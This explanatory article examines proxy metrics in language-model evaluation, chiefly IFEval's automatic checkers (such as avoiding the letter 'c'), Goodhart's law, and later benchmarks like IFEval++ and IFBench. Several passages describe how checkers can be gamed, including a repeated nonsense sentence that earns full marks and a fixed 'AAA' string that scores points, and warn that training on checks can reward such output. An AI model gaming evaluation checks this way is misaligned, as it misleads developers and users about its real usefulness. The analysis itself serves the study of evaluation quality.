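# Proxy metrics and true goals in evaluating language models: what easily checked tests such as letter avoidance measure and miss

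## What a proxy metric is and what the argument claims

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they want to know, because the proxy is easier to measure. Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend heavily on proxy metrics. Testers usually want to know how useful a model's answers are, but many tests record something much simpler, such as whether a text avoids the letter "c". Critics argue that such scores are weak evidence of quality, and that training models to raise them does damage. They use terms from machine learning, psychology and economics to make this argument.

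A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Every model does the same tasks under the same rule, so developers can use a number to answer the vague question of which model is better.

The *goal* of an evaluation is what people want to learn from it, in this case how useful a model's answers are to its users. The *proxy* is what the evaluation measures instead. Some gap between the two is normal. A driving test uses half an hour of driving to estimate how somebody will drive for years, and few people think this makes it worthless.

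A *checker* is a short program that tests whether an answer followed an instruction. A *verifiable instruction* is one simple enough for a checker to test, such as "use no commas". The checker for that instruction searches the text for a comma and returns a pass or a fail. It takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same text.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use one for instructions that no short program can check, such as "keep a professional tone", and often give it a *rubric*, a list of separate yes-or-no criteria for one task. A judge model can assess far more kinds of instructions than a comma search can, but it also makes mistakes, so someone has to check its grades.

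*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s while drafting standards for tests. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained when a tester needs the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. If a trustworthy outside measure exists, the tester can check how well people's test scores correlate with it. No single outside measure is good enough for a quality such as proneness to anxiety, so the tester has to build a case from many partial results, including correlations with things the test should track and the absence of correlations with things it shouldn't. A language model's usefulness also seems to be a quality that no single outside measure captures well enough.

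*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once somebody makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. Central banks had begun to set targets for whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. The relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The version most people quote now, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",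 comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

### Surge AI's version of the argument

Surge AI, a company that sells human-written data to AI developers, argued against easily checked tests in two essays. Both promote AdvancedIF, a benchmark the company helped Meta build.

The more general essay is Surge AI's *AdvancedIF and Our Philosophy on Building Benchmarks*. The company says academic test designers work backward from what they can easily build and verify. They test whether a model can write a paragraph without the letter "c" because that is easier to measure than whether it can write a good research proposal. They then assume that the proxy correlates with the goal. "Often, it doesn't," the company writes, and it says the industry ends up with models that are great at counting letters and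 terrible at writing.

In the other essay, Surge AI (2025) directed this argument at IFEval, a widely cited 2023 benchmark in which every instruction comes with a checker. The company grants that IFEval was great for its time but objects that its designers let the scoring method define "following instructions", so complete nonsense can earn full marks. It adds that the leading laboratories now train their models to raise the score. According to the essay, this training teaches models habits such as inserting words unnaturally to hit a frequency target or contorting sentences to avoid a forbidden letter. It gives them no practice at what users need, such as a cooking assistant that remembers, six turns later, that one family member has a dairy allergy.

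The essays contain three other complaints: language models write many of the test questions, many benchmarks accept only one right answer, and most cover a single exchange, although real users revise their requests as they go. These deserve attention, but they are separate from the argument about proxies. Even if human experts wrote every question in a long, realistic conversation, the benchmark's designers could still score the result by searching it for commas.

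Surge AI mostly offers examples as evidence. Neither essay reports a correlation between IFEval scores and writing quality, or compares one model's prose before and after training on letter constraints. One of the claims also looks overstated. Surge AI writes that the instructions people actually give and the instructions that a Python program can verify "have almost no overlap". Yet its main example of a realistic request, a set of standing orders for a fitness assistant, includes three rules that a short program could check: no more than two emojis per response, no exclamation points and no Markdown formatting. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the recommended benchmark, lists length and spelling among the kinds of instruction in its prompts. It also cites strong performance on IFEval as a sign that its own training method works, which would make little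 sense if the score meant nothing.

A test can be good even if it looks silly, as asking for a research proposal with no letter "c" does. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about something that the score on a block test may predict. They made a similar point about thermometers. An expanding column of mercury does not resemble the feeling of heat, but people came to rely on it because its readings moved with what they felt, different observers agreed on the readings, and regularities such as the melting points of materials came out more consistent when they used it. Letter avoidance could also predict something evaluators care about, but they would need to collect data to find out.

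Surge AI has a large commercial interest in the answer. On its website, it offers to build expert demonstrations, training tasks and rubrics for clients. If short programs were enough to measure usefulness, developers would need fewer experts to write such material, and Surge AI would have less to sell. Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, reported for Reuters that the firm took in more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use its services. He and colleagues, none of whom gives Surge AI as an affiliation, name the company as the outside vendor for their project, in which human experts wrote every prompt and rubric. Evidence from people who do not sell the alternative should therefore count for more, though Surge AI's commercial interest does not make the argument wrong.

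### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Some of that evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how the makers of benchmarks justify them, published in November 2025 by a team centred on the University of Oxford. The team started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". A small OpenAI model then screened out articles that plainly did not fit, such as those on the speed or energy use of models, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an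 old one.

The reviewers answered 21 questions about every paper. The questions distinguished the ability a benchmark's makers want to measure from the task they set and the metric they use to score it. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. One reviewer coded each paper, and a second sorted the responses into standard categories. The team ran the whole procedure twice for 46 papers to check whether reviewers agreed. Agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so small differences between the percentages below do not mean much.

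| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Exact matching for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| A judge model for at least part of the score | 17.1% |
| Human ratings for at least part of the score | 13.0% |

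About a fifth of the benchmark papers never define what they test, nearly half give no evidence that the test measures it, and five in six compare models without estimating how much of the difference is noise. About half of the benchmarks test something that experts define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness, so a paper's definition often doesn't settle what the test should measure. Fewer than one in ten use complete real-world tasks.

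The appendix has the figure most relevant to Surge AI's argument. The reviewers recorded whether each paper compared its benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical exam questions with a model's performance in supporting doctors. Out of roughly 450 entries, they recorded a plain yes for 23 and counted the benchmark as realistic in itself for another 119. About two thirds had no such comparison.

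The review supports one part of the argument quite well. Surge AI says that test designers assume the proxy tracks the goal, and the review shows that designers rarely check. It does not show whether the assumption is false. A benchmark may be good even if its makers never justified it, and Bean and colleagues did not set out to measure how misleading any of the 445 scores are. Their sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, some of which are very influential.

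Exact matching is a sensible way to mark arithmetic, and the review does not show that automatic scoring is the problem. Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as a worked example and judged it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although some models had probably seen its questions in training. Their concern about interpretation was that people extend the result from "maths problems" to "logical reasoning". The same score can be a good proxy for a narrow goal and a poor one for a broad goal. Similarly, a letter-avoidance checker may be an excellent measure of whether a model can avoid a letter, but what else can be concluded from the score is disputed.

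### Four claims to test separately

Surge AI's argument combines four claims that need different kinds of evidence, and a reader could reasonably accept some and reject others.

1. **The checker ignores quality.** This is a claim about how the test works. Anyone can examine it by reading the scoring program and seeing whether a bad answer would pass.

2. **High scores do not carry over to other instructions.** A model might do well on the instruction types in a benchmark and badly on types that its developers never trained it for. Researchers can test this by writing new verifiable instructions and comparing the two scores. They need no view about good writing to do so, because a checker can mark both sets.

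3. **Scores predict human ratings poorly.** Here the study takes a group of models, collects their benchmark scores and people's ratings of their answers, and computes how closely the two agree. Human ratings are themselves a stand-in for the goal, since people can like an answer that does not help them. They are still a good deal closer to it than a count of commas.

4. **Training on the checks makes answers worse.** Settling this takes an experiment, in which researchers reward a model for passing the checks and compare its answers before and after. The result to look for is *over-optimisation*, training that keeps raising the proxy while the goal stalls or falls.

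Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A checker that ignores quality could still predict human ratings if the models that obey fussy instructions also tend to write well, as in the example of the employer's block test. A score that predicts ratings well today could stop doing so once developers train on it. This happened to the central banks Goodhart described, which had chosen their targets because those measures had been the most reliable.

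## How a letter-avoidance test is built and scored

The first of the four claims is the easiest to settle, because anyone can read a scoring program and see what it doesn't check. The letter "c" example comes from IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), a benchmark that Google researchers released in November 2023. Zhou, Lu and colleagues explained why they built it and published the prompts in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023).

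### Why Google scored answers with programs

Zhou and colleagues wanted a standard way to measure how reliably a model follows its user's instructions, and they saw problems with both of the usual graders, people and judge models. People are slow and expensive, and different groups may grade the same answers differently, so other laboratories can't reproduce the result. A judge model is faster, but its grades are misleading when it has weaknesses of its own. Some instructions also lack a clear standard, so two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer has "a funny tone".

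IFEval includes only instructions that a simple program can check, which avoids the need for a judge. Later work suggests that the concern about judges was justified. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) compared six instruction-following benchmarks at IBM Research and marked only IFEval as objective and reproducible. On ComplexBench, another of the six, scores varied by up to 2% when the same judge model graded the same answers several times. A difference of that size between two models could come entirely from the grading.

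### The 25 instruction types and 541 prompts

IFEval has 25 types of verifiable instruction, in nine groups.

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Put the entire output in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given letter a set number of times |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at least 400 words |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
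| Added content | 2 | End with a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses |
| Opening and ending | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Kannada |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

A ban on a letter is a letter-frequency rule with the limit set at zero. Zhou and colleagues say they chose these instruction types because they are "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications". They thereby concede part of Surge AI's complaint, since an instruction could qualify just because it was easy to verify. They also name closer links to real-world applications as a future improvement.

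The simplest way to write the prompts would have been to attach a few rules to a task such as "write an essay". Some of the results would contradict themselves, for example by requiring five paragraphs in under 20 words. The wording would also hardly vary, so a high score might only show that a model knew one phrasing of each rule. To avoid this, the researchers worked in four steps:

1. They generated a set of base prompts and added one to three randomly selected instructions to the end of each.
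2. They gave a language model a few worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting, and used it to find illogical prompts, which they removed.
3. They used the same technique to reword each remaining prompt.
4. They checked and edited the reworded prompts by hand, one at a time.

This produced 541 prompts. According to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), they contain 834 instructions, or about one and a half per prompt.

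The random selection in the first step probably explains the stranger prompts, such as one for a job application letter that uses the word "the" at most once. Others are ordinary, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Japan in under 300 words, or for a text to be rewritten as exactly four bullet points. These are further evidence that checkable instructions overlap with the ones people really give.

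The same list also shows how little the checks cover. In one prompt, a user whose best friend drowned yesterday asks for condolences that avoid the words "died" and "drowned". A grieving person might well ask for that. The checker only searches the answer for those two words, so it would pass an answer that joked about swimming lessons instead of offering condolences.

### From an answer to a score

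Each prompt comes with a record for the scoring program. Zhou and Shbita print one for a prompt that asks for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and no more than two uses of the letter "i". The record holds the prompt, the instruction type (letter frequency), the letter, the relation "less than" and the number 3, but no criterion for the story.

If *x* is an answer and *i* is an instruction, the *strict* score is

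> strict(*x*, *i*) = 1 if *x* passes the check for *i*, and 0 otherwise.

This is sometimes too harsh. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the last sentence in bold. The bold formatting adds asterisks to the raw text, so a program that searches for the exact phrase reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a *loose* score, which gives the answer several chances. The program can make three edits: strip the asterisks, delete the first line (in case it is a greeting such as "Sure, here it is:") and delete the last line. Each edit is either on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the answer, including the unedited one. If *T*₁(*x*) to *T*₈(*x*) are those versions, then

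> loose(*x*, *i*) = 1 if strict(*T*ₜ(*x*), *i*) = 1 for at least one *t* from 1 to 8, and 0 otherwise.

The loose score can never be lower than the strict one. In a comment in the scoring code, Google Research (2024) describes it as "an upper bound for following instructions". The loose score can also produce false passes, because an answer that exceeds a 100-word limit may pass once the program has deleted a line. An empty answer fails under both scores, since otherwise a model could obey every ban in the benchmark by writing nothing.

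There are also two ways to add up the results. *Instruction-level* accuracy is the share of all 834 instructions that the model followed. *Prompt-level* accuracy is the share of the 541 prompts in which it followed every instruction. If a model answers the letter "c" prompt with 300 words and no commas but writes "change" once, it scores two out of three at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level.

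Combining the two ways of checking with the two ways of counting gives four accuracy scores. Zhou and colleagues reported all four for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google. They warned against comparing the two models directly because their sizes differ so much.

| Accuracy in 2023 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
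| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

Researchers have since used the name "IFEval score" for either one of these four measures or an average of them. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) reports instruction-level loose accuracy, the most lenient of the four. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, as does *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluations. GPT-4's 2023 answers score 85.4 on instruction-level loose accuracy, 81.3 on the average, and 76.9 on prompt-level strict accuracy. A reader needs to know which convention each published score follows before comparing them.

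### Scores in 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 broke at least one rule in nearly a quarter of the prompts. Much smaller models now do better. Wizwand's *Instruction on IFEval*, a web page that compiles benchmark results, lists 89.8 in May 2026 for Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wizwand's *Knowledge & Instruction Following on IFEval (Accuracy)* lists 90.02 for the same model in June and 91.31 for the nine-billion-parameter version. These figures are second-hand, and neither list names the scoring convention, but all three are higher than GPT-4's 2023 score under even the most generous convention.

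The nine-billion-parameter model tops its list, so the list evidently omits the strongest commercial models. Scores also have little room to rise above 91. With 541 prompts and a score near 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, as large as the gap between the two Qwen models. IFEval can still separate weak models from competent ones, but it ranks good ones poorly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicted in May that IFEval would itself saturate, meaning that the top models' scores would be too close to tell the models apart.

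Following rules in general is still an unsolved problem. *LIFT* (2026) tested models on prompts with increasing numbers of constraints. On its short prompts, the score of Qwen3-32B, an older Alibaba model, fell from 0.75 with few constraints to 0.58 with many, while the score of Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Following one or two rules at a time, which is mostly what IFEval tests, has become easy.

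Researchers still use IFEval because it takes little effort to run and its scoring is exact. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, published in November 2026, used it to check whether faster ways of generating text damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. The model passed 379 prompts with one of the faster methods and 380 with the ordinary method. This is a sensible use of the benchmark because the researchers were looking for damage and didn't need the score to measure general usefulness.

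### The research proposal without the letter "c"

The prompt that Surge AI made an example of is for a short proposal for a research project on how language evolves over time. It has three rules: no commas, no letter "c" and at least 250 words. An answer *x* passes the prompt if

> commas(*x*) = 0 and c(*x*) = 0 and words(*x*) ≥ 250,

where commas(*x*) is the number of commas in the answer, c(*x*) is the number of times the letter "c" occurs and words(*x*) is the number of words.

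Now take this sentence: "Birds fly north and the old words go home with them every warm spring". It has 14 words, no comma and no "c". Repeated 18 times without commas, it makes a text of 252 words that meets all three conditions. The text earns full marks at both levels, and under strict scoring, so the leniency of the loose score has nothing to do with it. (Surge AI offers its own line of nonsense about migrating birds, which has 16 words and would need 16 repetitions to pass.)

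A real proposal could contain this sentence: "We will interview forty families in one fishing town every five years and measure how their vowels shift." It also has no comma and no "c". Surge AI is right that the rule excludes "communication", "change", "lexical" and "syntactic", but a patient writer could still produce a decent proposal without them. The test would give that proposal the same score as the 18 flocks of birds.

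None of the benchmark's 25 checks measures how well the model did the task itself. In one prompt, the user asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires the answer to contain one of three phrases: "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." The checker tests only for one of these phrases, so a model that endorses the conspiracy theory passes. Surge AI's first claim, that the checker ignores quality, is therefore correct.

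A model that tries to answer the question and obeys the rules also gets a high score, so a high score doesn't imply that a model writes nonsense. An ordinary test run doesn't reward a model for ignoring the question, but training it on the checks alone could.

Surge AI's quotation of the prompt also omits the words "I want to make it challenging, so:", which the user writes before the three rules in Google's version. With those words, the request reads as a writing game of the kind people have long played for fun. A user who sets such a game wants the model to keep to the rules, so a fluent proposal full of "c"s would be a failure. Another prompt in the benchmark is also explicitly presented as a game of this kind, with the description "a constrained writing problem".

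So the quotation makes the prompt look sillier than it is. The clause doesn't justify the scoring, however, because the fun of such a game lies in writing something good despite the rule, and a player who handed in the birds would have missed the point. The clause also isn't evidence of what real users want. The researchers attached rules to tasks at random and then had a language model reword the result, so the model may have added the "challenging" line just to make an odd combination sound natural. Other letter rules come with no such explanation, as in a prompt for a 100-word advertisement for a company called "Drags and Races", without the letter "p".

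### A program that always prints "AAA"

Zhou and Shbita at IBM tested a baseline that ignores the prompt and always produces the same fixed string, such as "AAA", and it scored 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scores 19.72 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Zhou and Shbita concluded that IFEval can overestimate how well a model follows instructions.

The string "AAA" scores points because many of the rules are bans or upper limits. It contains no commas or forbidden words, stays under any word limit and meets the limit of two uses of the letter "i". It fails whenever the answer has to contain something, such as a keyword, a title or 250 words. On the letter "c" prompt, it would pass two of the three checks and fail the prompt as a whole.

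Zhou and Shbita do not name the scoring variant behind the fixed string's 17.55, but it is very likely the average of strict accuracy at the prompt and instruction levels. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists strict accuracy at both levels, although the leaderboard shows a single number. In a forum thread, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, one user guessed that this number is the average of the two. The guess fits the model discussed there, whose accuracies of 18.48 and 31.89 average to the published 25.19. It also fits the fixed string, because no whole number of passes gives 17.55% at either level. The nearest possible scores are 17.56% for the 541 prompts and 17.51% for the 834 instructions. GPT-2's 19.72 is likewise impossible at either level alone, so it is very likely an average too.

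The string "AAA" would have scored no better under loose scoring. It is a single line without asterisks, so each of the eight versions that loose scoring checks is either unchanged or empty, and an empty answer fails.

GPT-2 is also an odd model to compare against. Its developers trained it to guess the next word in raw text, not to follow instructions, and Hugging Face's *Test copy of openai-community/gpt2* notes that no humans labelled the data. The comparison is therefore between two systems that don't follow instructions, so their similar scores are unsurprising. It does show that the scale effectively starts somewhere below 20 rather than at zero.

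*DIAL* (2026) removed the instructions from IFEval's prompts and found that models still passed about 10% of the prompts at the prompt-level strict standard, because their ordinary answers happened to follow the missing instructions.

The lowest scores are therefore close to meaningless. In Hugging Face's leaderboard data, the three-billion-parameter model orca_mini_3b scores 7.42 and an eight-billion-parameter relative scores 8.24, so a program that prints "AAA" beats both. Hugging Face ran these two models without the special formatting that chat models usually expect, which may explain part of their low scores. But a model that attempts a full answer also has more opportunities to break a ban than a program that prints three letters.

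High IFEval scores are more reliable than low ones, since no fixed string scores anywhere near 90. Benchmarks that use a judge model have been much easier to score well on without reading the prompt. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which chose IFEval partly for this reason, cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a "null model" that gave constant, irrelevant answers reached top scores on three such benchmarks.

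### What avoiding a letter does measure

Letter rules are hard for language models because of how models represent text, which has little to do with writing ability. A model reads and writes *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and handles each token as a number. It receives "change" as one or two numbers that don't contain any letters, so it can identify the "c" only if it learned the spelling in training. To avoid a letter, it needs to have learned the spelling of every word it might use.

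*Grok (mis-)counting letters again*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes how xAI's chatbot Grok miscounted the "h"s in a text. When asked again more explicitly, Grok answered 17, but the correct count was 27. The post grants that counting letters "is not a key criterion of intelligence" but objects to the confidence of the false answer. This is an anecdote about one chatbot, and counting a letter is a different task from avoiding it, but it does show that a system can discuss a text fluently and still miscount its letters.

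A model that can run code, or write a private draft before it answers, can also get around the problem by searching the draft for the forbidden letter and replacing any words that contain it. A pass is then evidence that the model checks its work, and weaker evidence that it knows how to spell.

A letter ban also measures persistence, because a single slip fails the check. Suppose each word a model writes has an independent 1% chance of containing a banned "c". Its chance of writing 250 clean words is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the chance of a slip is 0.1% per word, the chance of a clean text rises to about 78%. Long texts therefore make the test sensitive to small differences in reliability. A single slip also breaks many useful instructions, such as a company's rule that its chatbot must never mention a competitor's product.

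This ability seems to be partly separate from the quality of the answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared ways of picking smaller, better sets of training examples. The selected data improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where training on the full set consistently did better. One way to deal with this is to score instruction-following and answer quality separately. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* did so with MathIF, which attaches verifiable instructions to mathematics problems and scores the mathematical answer separately. Good formatting then can't make up for a wrong answer, but the method only works where a program can check the answer as well.

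Following the rule can make the text worse. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 14 leading models on instructions to write with a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can use to recognise the text. The easiest rules applied only to the beginnings of sentences, and most models followed them without spoiling the text. On a harder set of rules, Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied so thoroughly that the detector caught all of its texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. At the same false-positive rate, the detector caught 55% of the texts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the perplexity of Gemini's texts, a measure of how unexpected the wording is to a language model, was roughly ten times that of the other models' texts, and a judge model gave Gemini's texts the lowest average quality score of all 14 models.

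## Whether high scores carry over to other instructions

An IFEval score could still be an easy way to estimate a broad ability, even though the checker ignores quality, if models that avoid the letter "c" on demand also do most other things that people ask of them. Surge AI thinks the score doesn't reflect such an ability. Researchers have tested this with instructions that differ more and more from those in the original benchmark: the same instructions in different words, new instructions that a program can still check, and instructions from real conversations.

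### The same instructions in different words

IFEval contains only one version of each prompt, so a model could pass a prompt and still fail a nearly identical one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, and called the extended benchmark IFEval++.

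One of the original prompts is for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Three of its nine variants reword the prompt but keep the same rule. Three add another rule that doesn't conflict with it, such as one blank line between paragraphs, although the checker still tests only the word count. The last three slightly change the rule or the task, for instance by setting the length at around 450 words.

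A second language model, which had the scoring code in its prompt, screened out variants that contradicted themselves or no longer matched their checks. When the researchers planted errors in 3,900 prompts, the model missed five. It also flagged some of Google's original prompts. Many of those were flawed or ambiguous, and the researchers corrected them before testing any models.

Their measure, reliable@*k*, gives credit only for a clean sweep. If *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are a model's answers to *k* versions of a prompt, then

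> reliable@*k* = 1 if *y*₁ to *y*ₖ all pass, and 0 otherwise.

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary IFEval accuracy, at the prompt level and under strict scoring. With *k* = 10, the model has to pass the original and all nine variants. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and the relative drop from the first score to the second ranged from 18.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model. The best open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, dropped 22.9%. The last column of the table below, added for comparison, gives the score each model would get if it had the same independent chance of passing every version.

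| Model | IFEval | All ten versions | Relative drop | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

Much of the size of these drops comes from arithmetic, because passing ten times in a row is harder than passing once, even if the wording makes no difference. If its failures fell at random, GPT-5 would pass all ten versions only about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). It and the other three models did better than chance would predict, so their failures must cluster on certain prompts, which they tend to fail in every version.

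A strong model's score carries over fairly well to slightly altered prompts, but a weak model's may not. The test is how far the *average* pass rate falls on new versions, and the published figures put an upper limit on that fall. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, so it must have passed each rewording at least that often. By the same reasoning, it passed at least 86.5% of the prompts with an extra rule and at least 88.7% of those with a changed rule or task. Its average over the nine new versions is therefore at least 88.5%, no more than about seven points below its IFEval score. For Qwen3-0.6B, the fall could be as large as 22 points.

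Consistency still matters to a company whose customers phrase the same request differently, and IFEval is a rough guide to it. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on all ten versions. In a pilot experiment, the researchers also varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800, in steps of ten. Small changes, such as from "at most 600" words to "at most 610", could make Qwen3-8B fail many of the prompts, even though any answer that obeys the lower limit also obeys the higher one.

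Many of these failures seem to be slips. When models had three attempts at each prompt and needed only one to pass, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than the much larger Llama model did with a single attempt. A developer could likewise generate several drafts and run the checker to find one that passes before the user sees it, so checkable instructions are some of the easiest to enforce without a better model.

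### New instructions that a program can still check

Rewording leaves the 25 instruction types unchanged, so a model trained on exactly those types could do well on IFEval++ too. A harder test needs types that the developer has never seen. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, IFBench, with 58 new verifiable instructions in seven groups: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and custom rules.

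Some of the new rules came from people outside the team, who described constraints they had tried with models. The researchers wrote others to cover skills they considered basic. They then kept only the rules that a short Python function could easily check. In a footnote, they concede that software can't easily check every constraint users give, and that tests of this kind concentrate on the ones programmers can implement. Surge AI gives a similar description of how academics choose what to test.

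The 300 prompts are more realistic than Google's. The researchers used unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, so that no model could have trained on them. They added one or two of the new rules to each request, and human annotators checked that the combination made sense. However, the rules did not come from the users. One of the 58 rules requires two statements for every question, which few people would ask for in a summary.

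In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Ai2's own eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's small set of rules, meaning that they had learned those rules without learning to follow rules in general.

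The gap may also exist because the new rules are harder. Pyatkin and colleagues say they deliberately included challenging ones. Their results for an earlier training stage of Tülu 3 suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. The model scored 45.3 on IFBench's counting rules, 35.2 on its format rules, 13.3 on its sentence rules and 7.0 on its word rules. All of these rules were new to the benchmark, so novelty can't easily explain such large differences between the scores.

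If models had overfitted, their IFEval scores would be inflated, but if IFBench is just harder, those scores could still be accurate for easy rules. A fairer test of overfitting would match old and new rules for difficulty, perhaps by measuring how often people follow each one correctly, and then compare the models' scores. The gap of more than 50 points for Tülu 3 is too large to dismiss, but it probably reflects both overfitting and the difficulty of the new rules.

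### IFBench scores in 2026

The best models have since closed much of the gap. In a May post promoting the benchmark, Ai2 (2026) published scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* page now lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 at its medium setting.

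These models can follow unfamiliar rules, but GPT-5.5's 75.9% on IFBench is still some 20 points below the older GPT-5's score on IFEval. Some strong models did much worse on IFBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 18 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although both had 57 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability.

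Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put most of their effort into coding and using software tools, and that this work rarely improves how well models follow complex instructions. If he is right, this skill is narrower than the phrase "instruction following" suggests. A low score could also reflect developers' training choices. A model that gives a clear answer but doesn't follow an awkward rule about the ratio of statements to questions fails the check, though some users would prefer its answer. The scores alone don't show whether a model is unable to obey such a rule or gives it low priority.

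Ai2 concedes that each constraint "might seem arbitrary on its own", but argues that together they resemble the common case where a user asks for several things at once and one omission can ruin the answer.

The defence describes a familiar situation but fits IFBench poorly. *LIFT*, which compared several instruction-following benchmarks, reports that IFBench prompts contain at most two constraints, none of them about content. A test of juggling several requests would presumably need more than two, and they could all be ordinary ones, such as three paragraphs, a friendly tone and no mention of the price. The defence explains why a benchmark should combine rules, but not why it should require consecutive words to start with different letters.

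*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, tests whether models can follow instructions that go against habits they picked up in training. Half of its 1,012 questions are in Chinese and half in English. Some ask for advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, some for code without comments, and some for deliberately wrong answers. The paper doesn't claim that these instructions are useful in practice. It defends them by comparing the benchmark to an IQ test, which can measure a general ability even though nobody meets its puzzles in daily life.

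That comparison is reasonable but limited. As with Cronbach and Meehl's block test, someone has to show that the scores predict what matters, which here is how models handle ordinary requests.

The results show that training habits can get in the way of following simple instructions. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 75.66%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 54.22% in the version that reasons before it answers and 40.28% in the version that doesn't. The difference between the two versions was larger on unconventional formatting, at 57.91% against 21.72%. The team scored the answers with judge models instead of a program. After the team tuned the judges for each type of question, they agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

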